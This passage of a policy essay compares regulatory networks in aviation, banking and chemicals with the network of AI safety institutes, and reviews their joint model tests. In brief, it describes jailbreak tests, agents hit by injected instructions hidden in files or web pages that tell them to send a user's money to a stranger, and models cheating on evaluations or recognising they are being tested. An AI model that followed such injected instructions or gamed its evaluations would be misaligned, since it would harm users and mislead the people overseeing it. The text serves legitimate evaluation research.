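Historians disagree about whether Europe needed an agency. Schout concludes that the criticism of the JAA was largely unjustified and that officials were prone to groupthink. By his account, Peters and Pierre (2009) thought the JAA was an "amazingly loose" club and that the agency served the public interest better. They also argue that a new institution depends as much on others complying with it and tolerating it as on its own organisation. On either view, the JAA did not become an agency just by doing its job well.

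Governments first tried to create the agency by treaty. In June 1998 the transport ministers of the fifteen EU countries agreed to set it up as an international organisation, with membership open to all 27 countries in the JAA. FlightGlobal reported that it could exist within eighteen months. The Commission and national experts drafted a convention under which the organisation's rules would apply directly in every member country and a special court would review them.

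Legal and political obstacles then emerged. Ratajczyk (2014) reports in *Regional aviation safety organisations* that the Irish and Italian delegations argued that binding rules from outside the EU would require constitutional changes and possibly referendums. EU law probably did not allow the Community to give such broad powers to an outside body. The Commission also doubted that the European Parliament and the national parliaments would agree to delegate so much. Claude Probst, a Commission official, said in remarks reported by Learmount that Europe was unlikely to get a supranational authority without a transitional system that first won the confidence of the JAA's members.

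In June 2000 the ministers accepted an agency inside the EU's existing institutions as the most practical alternative. In 2002 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002*, and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took over from the JAA in 2003. The regulation required member states to accept, without further checks, certificates issued under the common rules, and it allowed EASA to certify types of aircraft.

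Probst, quoted by George, said that the Commission had decided to use the JAA's work for EASA instead of "re-inventing the wheel", and Schout found that EASA took over the JAA's requirements almost word for word. EASA also joined the JAA, the network it was replacing, under the *Protocol to the Cyprus Arrangements*, signed in November 2003. Where the Community had exclusive competence, EASA cast the votes of all the EU's national authorities. New members of the JAA had to promise to associate themselves with the EU system. The remaining members dissolved the JAA in June 2009.

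EASA is still not a complete regulator. It drafts general rules, but the EU's political institutions pass them, because European case law forbids giving an agency wide discretion over policy. It also depends heavily on national authorities for its experts. Member states can now face legal action for ignoring the rules, although the Commission has been reluctant to take them to court.

### Europe's banking supervisors

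The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) began work on 1 January 2004. Like the institutes' network, it consisted of national bodies that compared their methods and wrote guidance, but its members already had legal power over banks. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 January 2009* (2009), which gave the committee a new founding text, states that the committee "does not have any regulatory powers at Community level". It could issue non-binding guidelines, review its members' practices, encourage joint inspection teams and offer voluntary mediation when supervisors disagreed.

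Its members were to decide by consensus if they could, and otherwise by qualified majority, a weighted vote in which larger countries count for more. A supervisor that didn't follow a guideline only had to be prepared to explain why. This procedure put some pressure on members but still let them refuse, and the Network could adopt something similar without a treaty.

In November 2008 the Commission had asked de Larosière's group for proposals because the financial crisis had revealed "failures in supervision", according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2009)252* (2009). The group reported on 25 February 2009, about a month after the Commission had renewed CEBS's mandate without giving it binding powers. It recommended turning CEBS and its sister committees for insurance and securities into European authorities. According to IAS Plus, the main additions included legally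 binding mediation between national supervisors and binding supervisory standards. Most responses to the Commission's public consultation supported the reforms (European Commission, 2009).

The European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010) in November 2010, using the EU's existing power to legislate for the internal market. They agreed at first reading, as the European Parliament's *European Banking Authority (EBA)* (2010) records. The European Banking Authority replaced CEBS on 1 January 2011, less than two years after the group's report.

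In this case a crisis caused the change, not a gradual accumulation of shared work. The committee's seven years of guidelines were still useful, since the new authority took over its ongoing tasks, according to the EBA's *CEBS archive*. But the EU gave CEBS no binding powers before the crisis, though it could have done so at any time.

The EBA, which grew out of the network, has fewer powers than its name suggests. It drafts technical standards, which the Commission adopts, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2010/1093*. The regulation left the everyday supervision of banks to national authorities, according to the text on Lexploria. When the euro countries wanted a common supervisor in 2013, the EU gave the job to the European Central Bank rather than the EBA, which kept its existing role, according to EU Monitor.

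### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision shows that a network can spread its rules widely without legal powers. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set it up at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and caused losses at banks abroad. The committee has since expanded to 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, it still has no formal supranational authority, and its decisions have no legal force.

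In 1988 the members of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed that, by the end of 1992, international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is the money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything, and risk weighting requires a bank to hold more of it for a risky loan than for a safe one. No country was legally obliged to adopt the rule, but more than a hundred eventually did so through their own laws or regulations, which made it binding on their banks.

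Ethan Kapstein's history of the agreement, *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), fits the undercutting part of the growth argument. After the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, would gain an advantage if not held to the same requirement. Years of discussion in Basel did not produce a common rule. In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on one. Other countries, whose banks now faced the prospect of having to meet it in New York and London, soon negotiated a wider agreement with them.

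Shared analysis helped the supervisors design the capital rule, but they accepted it because of the threat to market access. Something similar could happen in AI if the United States and another large market required the same tests. Joint testing by ten institutes would give the two governments a method, but they would need some other reason to require it.

The committee has also found a way to check on its members without becoming an agency. Since 2012, teams of experts from other member countries have assessed whether each jurisdiction's rules match the agreed standards, and the committee publishes the results. In 2014 the assessors judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant". Banks and investors could see the finding, but the committee could not penalise the EU. This weakness became clearer in January 2023, when the EU, the UK and the United States all missed the deadline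 for the final part of the reforms agreed after the financial crisis.

### Accepting each other's chemical tests

Since 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has run a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data to address a problem much like the one that worries AI developers. Several governments had started to require safety data on chemicals, and a company that sold the same substance in many countries might have to repeat the same experiments in each. Governments also had reason to distrust data they had not collected. In the 1970s American inspectors had discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest testing laboratories, had falsified results.

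The system has two sets of rules. The OECD Test Guidelines describe how to carry out particular tests, such as measuring whether a chemical irritates the skin. The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory plans, records and archives its work, so that an inspector can later reconstruct it. Each country's monitoring authority inspects the laboratories in that country, and experts from other countries periodically evaluate the authority. If a laboratory follows both sets of rules, the other members must accept its data.

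Under the OECD's system for sharing chemical safety data, members must accept each other's test data, but each decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. A Japanese regulator can receive a study from a Canadian laboratory, decide that the chemical is too dangerous and ban it, even if Canada allows it. Governments can accept this arrangement much more easily than a common regulator. It is still a legal obligation, because OECD decisions bind the members that agree to them. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997, and India, Brazil, South Africa and Singapore have done so. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saved governments and industry more than €300 million a year.

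Mutual recognition of this kind could be a step towards something larger, or it could be the Network's final form. Suppose the British institute tests a model and the Japanese institute accepts the results. The developer saves time, fewer people see the model before its release, and Japan still decides for itself what to do. No international regulator takes part. A government satisfied with this arrangement has less reason to want one, so the Network might not develop beyond mutual recognition.

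The institutes would first need their own equivalent of good laboratory practice. They would have to record which version of the model they tested, what tools it had, how many attempts it got and how hard the testers tried to bring out its full ability. Someone would also have to inspect the testers. A developer can change a model after the test, which may make the result worthless, whereas a chemical substance stays the same. Mutual acceptance of test data also saves chemical companies money only because the law requires them to submit data. An AI developer gains little from a second government's promise to accept its test results if no law requires it to submit them there.

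### Did the agencies need a legislature above the states?

The table compares the four cases.

| Network | Began | Powers as a network | What changed | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Aviation Authorities | Cyprus Arrangements, 1990 | Common requirements without direct legal force; could withdraw mutual recognition | The single aviation market created demand for binding rules; a treaty failed; the EU legislated in 2002 | EASA replaced it from 2003 |
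| Committee of European Banking Supervisors | 2004 | Advice, non-binding guidelines, voluntary mediation | The financial crisis; the EU legislated in 2010 | The EBA replaced it in 2011 |
| Basel Committee | 1974 | Standards without legal force; peer assessments since 2012 | More members joined, but its legal status did not change | Still a committee |
| OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data | 1981 | Members must accept each other's test data | Non-members could join from 1997 | Still no common regulator |

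These four cases fit the hypothesis that a network becomes an agency only where its member states already share a legislature. The EU could create EASA and the EBA by passing ordinary laws. The members of the Basel Committee and the OECD have no shared legislature, and their networks have not become agencies. Four cases cannot prove the hypothesis, especially since EU countries also share a market and a court, either of which might explain the difference.

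The failed aviation treaty is better evidence than the pattern because the same governments wanted the same kind of agency for the same industry in both attempts. They couldn't create it by treaty, but they did so through the EU within about three years of changing course. Ratajczyk concludes that EASA "could not exist without the EU". He also looked at regional aviation safety organisations elsewhere and found none that could pass binding legislation itself.

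A legislature is not enough by itself. The EU had one throughout the life of CEBS but gave the committee no binding powers until a crisis made the old arrangement hard to defend. Not every international agency needs a legislature, either. States created the IAEA directly by treaty, without waiting for a network of national inspectors to turn into it. The hypothesis is therefore about growth from a network, as the growth argument is, and has little bearing on whether governments could found an AI agency from scratch. States without a common legislature can also accept a narrow legal duty to one another, as they did in the OECD's chemical system.

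In all four precedents, national governments already regulated the industry before their cooperation matured, and this difference from the Network may matter more than the previous one. Aviation authorities could ground aircraft, supervisors could discipline banks, and chemical regulators could demand data. They cooperated because having separate national rules was costly or dangerous. In the growth argument, testing comes first and binding rules follow, so these cases give little support to its early steps. They are more encouraging about what might happen once several countries have comparable AI laws.

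The EU's legislature has authority over only two of the Network's ten members, France's institute and the European AI Office. The other eight would have to agree to an agency by treaty, and in the United States a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. European countries with a long history of shared lawmaking could not set up an agency by treaty even for aircraft safety, on which their experts largely agreed. The Basel Committee and the OECD's chemical system are more realistic models for the Network as a whole, and both would leave binding decisions with national governments.

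## What have the institutes' joint tests shown?

Under the OECD's chemical system, a regulator can accept a foreign laboratory's data because both countries follow the same written test methods. The Network's members ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 to find out how close they are to a similar arrangement for AI. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the institutes could test them without the developers' permission.

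| Exercise | Results published | Leaders | Models tested | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | Three public question sets |
| Multilingual | February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | About 6,000 newly translated prompts; over 130,000 attempts at cybersecurity tasks |
| Agents | July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed | 9, for fraud and data leaks | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |

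### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between good models, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, but the members wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama.

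One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Singapore still measured a score of 89.9%, against 96.4% for the United States. The technical staff, who met every week, exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of an answer and that their programs extracted the final answer differently. If a program cuts the model off too early, a problem it could have solved counts as a failure. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score was 94.8%.

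The results on another benchmark, SQuAD2.0, differed because the teams instructed the model differently, which debugging couldn't fix. The model answers questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer, so the test shows whether the model makes things up. The American team told the model to reason before answering, spent extra time improving the instructions, and scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and the UK both gave basic instructions. Singapore added four examples and scored 77.5, while the UK gave no examples and scored 73.3.

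The institutes differed in elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model to show its full ability. None of the three scores is wrong. The British figure is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American figure to what a skilled one would. The members concluded that the right amount of effort depends on the purpose of the test, and that scores for several elicitation strategies describe a model better than a single score. A nine-point gap hardly matters in a reading test, but in a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, the institute that tried less hard might wrongly report that the model is harmless.

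Only the American institute ran the last benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written all its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, and the network's members thought native speakers could make the comparison fairer.

### Ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the next exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in Telugu or Kiswahili as in English. The institutes used up to 699 prompts in each language. About a third were attempts to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its rules), and the rest concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Another AI model classified each answer as acceptable or not, and then people who knew the language checked the classifications.

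*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Jailbreaks were the most successful kind of attack.

The findings about scoring matter more for a future system of shared results. The human reviewers disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin answers. In Japanese, the judge erred only by accepting answers that the reviewers had rejected. Out of 400 answers that one model gave to a set of prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, the Japanese reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of the 30 that the reviewers found unacceptable.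 Often the tested model had begun with a warning and then given the harmful advice, and the judge had treated the warning as sufficient. An institute without Japanese speakers would therefore have reported about half as many failures for the first model, with no reason to doubt its figure.

Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. Two answers about disabling copyright protection, one in English and one in French, had similar content, but only the English reviewer thought the answer was too vague to be useful. The Canadian institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that one prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that supplies it breaks no Canadian law. Clearer scoring instructions might have settled the French case, but the Canadian one depends on national law, which the members can't settle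 by improving their tests. However, according to Vij and colleagues, over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the model had actually given a different answer.

The exercise provides less evidence about whether two institutes would get the same result. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the main figures come from a single run in each. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments, to see whether the environment affected the results.

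The UK ran a separate part on cybersecurity. It gave Mistral Large ten attempts at each task in Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and in a benchmark France had developed for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated tasks so the members could test whether the model was worse at hacking in another language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates for this part, but it records progress since the pilot. The members agreed on their prompts before they started and spent less time afterwards working out why their results differed.

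### Agents

The third exercise dealt with agents, AI systems that plan a course of action and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. The members published the first results on 17 July 2025, to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise was their largest up to then, and nine of the ten members took part.

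The list of participants does not include the United States, which had co-led the pilot and helped analyse the cybersecurity results in the second exercise, but the other members used software that CAISI had written for running Cybench. CAISI also stayed in the Network's discussions about evaluation. It hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

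Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to commit a crime. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. Other tasks were innocent requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting the contents of a file that happened to include a password. All the tools were simulated, so no real harm could result.

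*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of the two models behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller in about 23%. Both rates are much lower than in the multilingual exercise, although the models and tasks were different. Having learned from that exercise, the members used two AI judges instead of one, and kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet so that the reviewers would make up their own minds. The judges still disagreed with the reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

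Some of the disagreement came from the definition of safe behaviour, such as whether an agent leaks data if it sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The members found that they should have settled such cases before the tests. The Canadian institute noticed a subtler problem in the Farsi results. With innocent users, both models were safer in Farsi than in English, even when a file or web page contained a malicious instruction. But the models seemed to have resisted these instructions mainly because they weren't good enough at following instructions in Farsi, and the institute expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Two institutes could therefore agree on a model's pass rate and still misinterpret it.

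The UK led the work on hacking. The European AI Office, Australia and the UK's institute tested two open-weight models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They first ran the tests with the same settings to check that their systems matched, and then each changed different settings to see the effect.

Most of the changes had little effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could read and write during a task, or changing its instructions, produced almost no extra successes. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did matter for one model, whose average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest values. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. With standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. This suggests that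 small differences between two institutes' settings needn't prevent a useful comparison. But Seah and colleagues tested only two models and warn that more capable ones might make better use of extra resources.

The institutes also found faults in the tests themselves. On Intercode, 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's showed signs of problems with the computing environment. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these make a model look less capable than it is, and a government that receives only the final score could not detect them.

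The written report needs checking against the data because it is inconsistent about which model did worse at high temperatures. It lists Model E in the results section but Model F in the key findings, and UK AISI's summary repeats the claim about Model F. A foreign regulator choosing settings for its own test of Model F could easily be misled.

### Why the method has to come before the rule

The number of attempts a model gets at each task is one of the most important choices. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and for Model F the number was 45. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises could count a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds.

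An invented example shows what this choice could do to a law. Suppose that two countries each require extra safeguards for any AI model that solves at least 50% of an agreed set of hacking tasks. A new model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a single attempt, and its attempts are independent of one another. The first country's institute allows one attempt per task and expects a score of 30%. The second country's institute allows five and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance that all five fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%, so the expected score is

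1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

The developer has to add safeguards in the second country but not in the first, although the model, the tasks and the wording of the law are the same. Two attempts would have been enough to cross the line, since a 30% chance of success per attempt gives a 51% chance of at least one success in two attempts (1 − 0.7²).

Neither institute has made a mistake. A single attempt measures how often someone who tries once would succeed, while five attempts give a better idea of what could be done by a determined attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

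The countries can convert one score into the other only if the model is equally likely to solve every task. A model that always solves the same 30 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 70 would score 30% with either one attempt or five. Real models fall between these two cases, as the Intercode results show, so a model that averages 30% in single attempts could score anywhere from 30% to 83% with five. To work out the five-attempt score, a government that knows only the 30% would need the record of repeated attempts at each task. In the pilot, too, the institutes had to share detailed records before they could explain why their results differed.

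A numerical threshold therefore has no definite meaning until governments agree on the testing method. If they pass the laws first, any later agreement on the method will change which models the law covers in at least one country. In the example, moving both countries to five attempts would bring the model under the first country's law. The institutes might see this as a technical correction, but the developer would see a new regulation, and parliament might want another vote. Agreeing on the method first avoids this, so the growth argument is right about the order. But the example doesn't show that a shared method will lead to a shared rule, and some rules, such as a duty to report accidents, don't depend on test scores.

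### The British and American tests before release

In late 2024, the British and American institutes also tested two models before their public release. Anthropic gave them access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released that October, and OpenAI gave them access to o1, which it fully released in December. These tests were closer to a regulator's work than the Network's exercises were, because the institutes depended on the developers for access and looked for dangerous abilities.

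The institutes asked the models questions about biology and gave them hacking and programming tasks. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Each institute mostly ran its own tests, and their joint reports presented both sets of findings side by side. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of a public set of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model, and that publicly known jailbreaks usually defeated Claude's built-in safeguards.

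These findings had no visible effect on either release. The institutes couldn't block a model, and they published each report only after the developer had released the model it covered. They didn't say whether either model was safe enough to release. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes likewise warned readers not to treat the results of its multilingual exercise as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

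In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, the legal reporter Frank Hersey (2024) saw the Anthropic test and the pilot as the "first real signs of collaboration" between the institutes. He also asked whether the collaboration would last, since the UK seemed less inclined to make developers hand over their models and the American institute's future was in doubt. It continued into 2025, when both institutes again examined OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release. By then, most of the public information came from the companies rather than from joint reports by the institutes. Single institutes published some of the 2026 evaluations, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much testing the two still do together.

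### Could one institute rely on another's result?

The joint exercises show that institutes from very different countries can test a model together and can often find out why their results differ. Each exercise also corrected some faults of the one before, which suggests that the members are learning. But mutual recognition would require one government to act on another's result without repeating the test or taking part in it, and none of the exercises tried this.

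The pilot came closest to independent replication, because three teams ran the same benchmarks on the same model. Their first results differed by up to 6.5 points in maths and 9.4 in reading. The maths scores converged only after the teams reviewed each other's code, which a government relying on a foreign result would not normally do. In the later exercises, Singapore ran most of the language tests, while the other members mainly translated tasks and reviewed answers. This divided the work efficiently but produced few independent results to compare.

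Chemistry laboratories have a standard way to check whether they can trust each other's work. An organiser sends them all the same sample and compares their separate analyses. The institutes could do the same with an AI model. They would agree on a written method and on how large a difference in results they could tolerate, then test the model without seeing each other's work. In the pilot, the members had already discussed registering their methods in advance. It would be best to repeat the trial with an unreleased model, since governments would most want to rely on each other's tests for those models.

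Secrecy would make this harder, because the most important tests concern weapons and cyberattacks, and an institute may not want to show its questions even to an ally. The members avoided this problem by relying mostly on public benchmarks. They have since started writing guidance based on what they learned, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still lists what evaluators should share as an open question.

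The other members would probably need to rely on American results more than any others, because most of the leading developers are American. Yet the United States was not listed as a participant in the third exercise, in which three members ran the same hacking tests with the same settings to check that their systems matched.

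## How far have the members agreed on common standards?

The Network's members have agreed in writing on how evaluators should plan, run and record some kinds of AI test. The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't cover how dangerous a model may be before a government intervenes, which is the question that matters most to a regulator.

When the network launched in November 2024, the European Commission announced that the members would endorse their first joint text, a statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. Its AI Office coordinated the statement with the UK. The statement described general qualities of a good assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility. The joint tests soon showed that institutes could follow such principles and still get different scores. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego to look for methods they could all recommend.

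### The consensus of February 2026

The members published the outcome on 12 February 2026, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). UK AISI lists eight points of agreement:

- Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should match their elicitation to their purpose, and measure either the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
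- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should describe each evaluation separately in their reports.
- They should state the main findings in language that non-specialists can understand.
- They should report how uncertain the results are, and design tests whose results hold in the real world.
- They should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

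The points about elicitation and languages repeat lessons from the joint tests. All eight points are sensible, but they leave most of the decisions that affect a score to the evaluator. In the American announcement, NIST called them a "preliminary consensus" and noted that they reflected much of CAISI's own work.

The members also left five questions open after talking to AI companies. They had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how a particular ability could lead to real harm. They also had not settled what evaluators should do first when money and staff are short, or how much to disclose about tests of dangerous abilities. They could not agree on how flexible a template for reports should be, and they had not found a standard way to test a complete AI system, such as a chatbot with its filters and search tools, rather than the model inside it.

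A regulator would need an answer to the first question in particular, because a high test score is not by itself proof of danger.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

The UK, as the Network's coordinator, led the work of turning these points into detailed guidance. The members completed the first document, *Best Practice*, about five months later, in time for their meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, and does not commit the ten institutes to following it in their own tests.

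The members' advice covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another AI model marks the answers. Most of these measure what a model can do. The advice deals only with running existing tests, not writing new ones. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests that need expert judgement, studies of how a model tends to behave, and experiments that measure whether people do a task better with a model's help than with, say, an internet search. Much of the advice also applies to agents, and AISI reports that the members will give agents particular attention in their next texts.

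These omissions limit the document's value to a regulator. A government would probably want experiments with people and expert opinion, as well as a score on a set of questions, to find out whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon. The members also left out how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows every recommendation still has no agreed way to say what a score means.

The members recommend that evaluators write down why they are testing, then define exactly what they want to measure and which aspects they will leave out, before they survey the available benchmarks. Evaluators should read some of the questions themselves where possible, consider whether the questions might have been in a model's training data, and avoid benchmarks on which the best models all score too highly to be told apart. The members warn that automation can tempt evaluators to measure whatever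 a computer can mark easily, so they recommend checking a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement, as reviewers did in the multilingual exercise.

The best-practice document gives different advice on marking and prompting. Marking "should always be comparable", so evaluators should use the same criteria and the same judge for every model. Prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators should keep them constant to test whether a particular prompt works better on one model than another, but may adapt them to each model to measure the most it can do. The three institutes that got different reading scores in the Network's pilot could all have followed this advice without changing their methods, though they would have had to record and justify them.

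The advice on elicitation is more specific. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions will overestimate how well it does on new ones. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. They recommend dividing the questions into three separate groups. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour on two to five questions, refines the prompts on 70–80% of the set, and uses the remaining 20–30% only once, for the final score.

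This division works badly for small benchmarks. A set of 40 tasks, the size of the hacking benchmark Cybench, would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, and two or three lucky successes would change the result a lot. The members describe the percentages as a rule of thumb and say the number of questions matters more than the proportion, so two careful evaluators might divide the same benchmark differently.

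The members also left the number of attempts to the evaluator, who should choose a scoring method that suits the purpose and document it. This choice can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold, so a government that wanted to write a score into law would still have to set the number of attempts itself.

The section on record-keeping comes closest to the rules that let governments accept each other's chemical data. Evaluators should keep a complete record of the model's inputs and outputs, and the record of any other AI model used for marking. They should note the model's version, the exact version of the test code, all the settings, and which company ran the model, because some providers run a model in a compressed or faulty form that makes it less capable. They should also look for signs that the model cheated, for example by finding a file with the answers, or recognised that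 it was being tested. An outsider could use these records to reconstruct an evaluation and find mistakes, as inspectors do in chemical laboratories, but the Network's members have not appointed anyone to do this.

Nearly all of the recommendations use the word "should". The members use "may" for options, such as having several AI judges mark the same answers. They tell evaluators only once that they "must" do something, which is to make sure that any measure of typical performance reflects how the model would perform in practice. The document sets no penalty for failing to do this and no procedure for checking whether evaluators have done it.

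In an ISO standard, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a laboratory that ignores a recommendation can still claim to comply. To turn the Network's document into a standard that evaluators could pass or fail, its drafters would have to replace many instances of "should" with "shall" and settle questions that the members left open. For example, "Document the number of attempts" might become "the evaluator shall make ten attempts at each task", which would require the institutes to agree on the number.

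### The American draft behind the document

The members based much of their text on NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices that CAISI published as a draft on 30 January 2026, with public comments open until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They are for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or evaluate AI, and come in three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on the reliability of AI agents, a subject on which the Network has not yet issued guidance.

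The Network's document follows the order of the first two parts of the American draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for details. It adopts the draft's three principles for designing a test, which are comparability, resemblance to real use, and cost control. It has no equivalent of the draft's section on analysing and reporting results. The members intended to add more specific advice for outside evaluators, particularly on elicitation. They took some of this advice from the British institute, including the division of questions into three groups, and also drew on a Singaporean guide to testing applications.

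This is an efficient way to reach agreement, because evaluators don't have to choose between an American method and an international one. It also gives the United States a reason to stay involved. NIST wrote that CAISI took part to promote technical practices that encourage innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. But in July the best-practice document still cited the American text as an initial public draft. If CAISI changes its practices in the final version, the other nine members will have to revise their joint text or let the two diverge.

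### What the members published on the open questions

Several members wrote their own papers on the questions left unresolved in San Diego. Each paper represents one institute's view, and the others have not adopted it as guidance.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) starts from the observation that people use applications, not bare models. A general model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay out the wrong refund. The institute recommends giving testers the same access, filters and tools as ordinary users, in an environment cut off from live systems. It also recommends checking an agent's result, how the agent reached it, and whether the agent did what it claimed. The institute admits that such results depend so much on context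 that they are hard to compare. This makes mutual recognition harder, since a Japanese regulator might learn little about a Japanese bank's chatbot from a Singaporean test of another application, even if both use the same model.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing as much as possible by default. Evaluators should explain their purpose and methods, identify the exact model and settings, describe the limits of the results and declare conflicts of interest. They should also report a range around each score to show how far it might vary with a different set of similar questions. In the institute's example, a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly and the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right isn't necessarily better.

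The Canadian institute would withhold questions that contain dangerous knowledge, methods for getting past safeguards, and enough of each test set to prevent developers from training their models on it. It proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies and the developer. It would trust the Network's members, among others, with methods for breaking safeguards, and thinks they would be well suited to holding secret test questions. If the members accepted this role, they would hold information that a future overseer would need. However, the institute's paper does not propose any duty to share that information, and the members have not said how they would protect one another's secrets.

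A paper by France's INESIA addresses how to run evaluations with limited resources. According to AISI, it recommends that evaluators first work out who will use the results, for what decision, and which results would change that decision. They can then begin with quick tests that need few resources and go deeper if they find signs of a problem. The EU faces a similar question in enforcing its AI Act. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) announced research by its AI Office and scientific service on how evaluations can give useful information about risk without burdening developers too much. In the EU, the depth of testing has legal consequences, because developers of the most advanced models must assess the risks, and too light a test might not satisfy the law.

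The Canadian paper also mentions a post by the AI Office's safety unit in the same series. The Canadian institute wants report templates to remain flexible, which leaves the disagreement from San Diego largely unchanged.

### How guidance becomes a standard

While the Network was still being planned, some governments expected it to help produce standards. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, ministers committed both countries to a network that would speed up the development of AI safety standards and said they would work with the bodies that write them.

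The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and committees. They run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Kristina Fort's 2024 paper, reports that the committee then had 39 participating members and had published 31 AI standards. An AI safety institute cannot submit its guidance directly, because each country has one representative, usually its national standards body. The institute would have to persuade that body to propose a new standard, or get one of its own experts nominated to the group that drafts it. The committee's members then negotiate a text and vote on it, with one vote per country.

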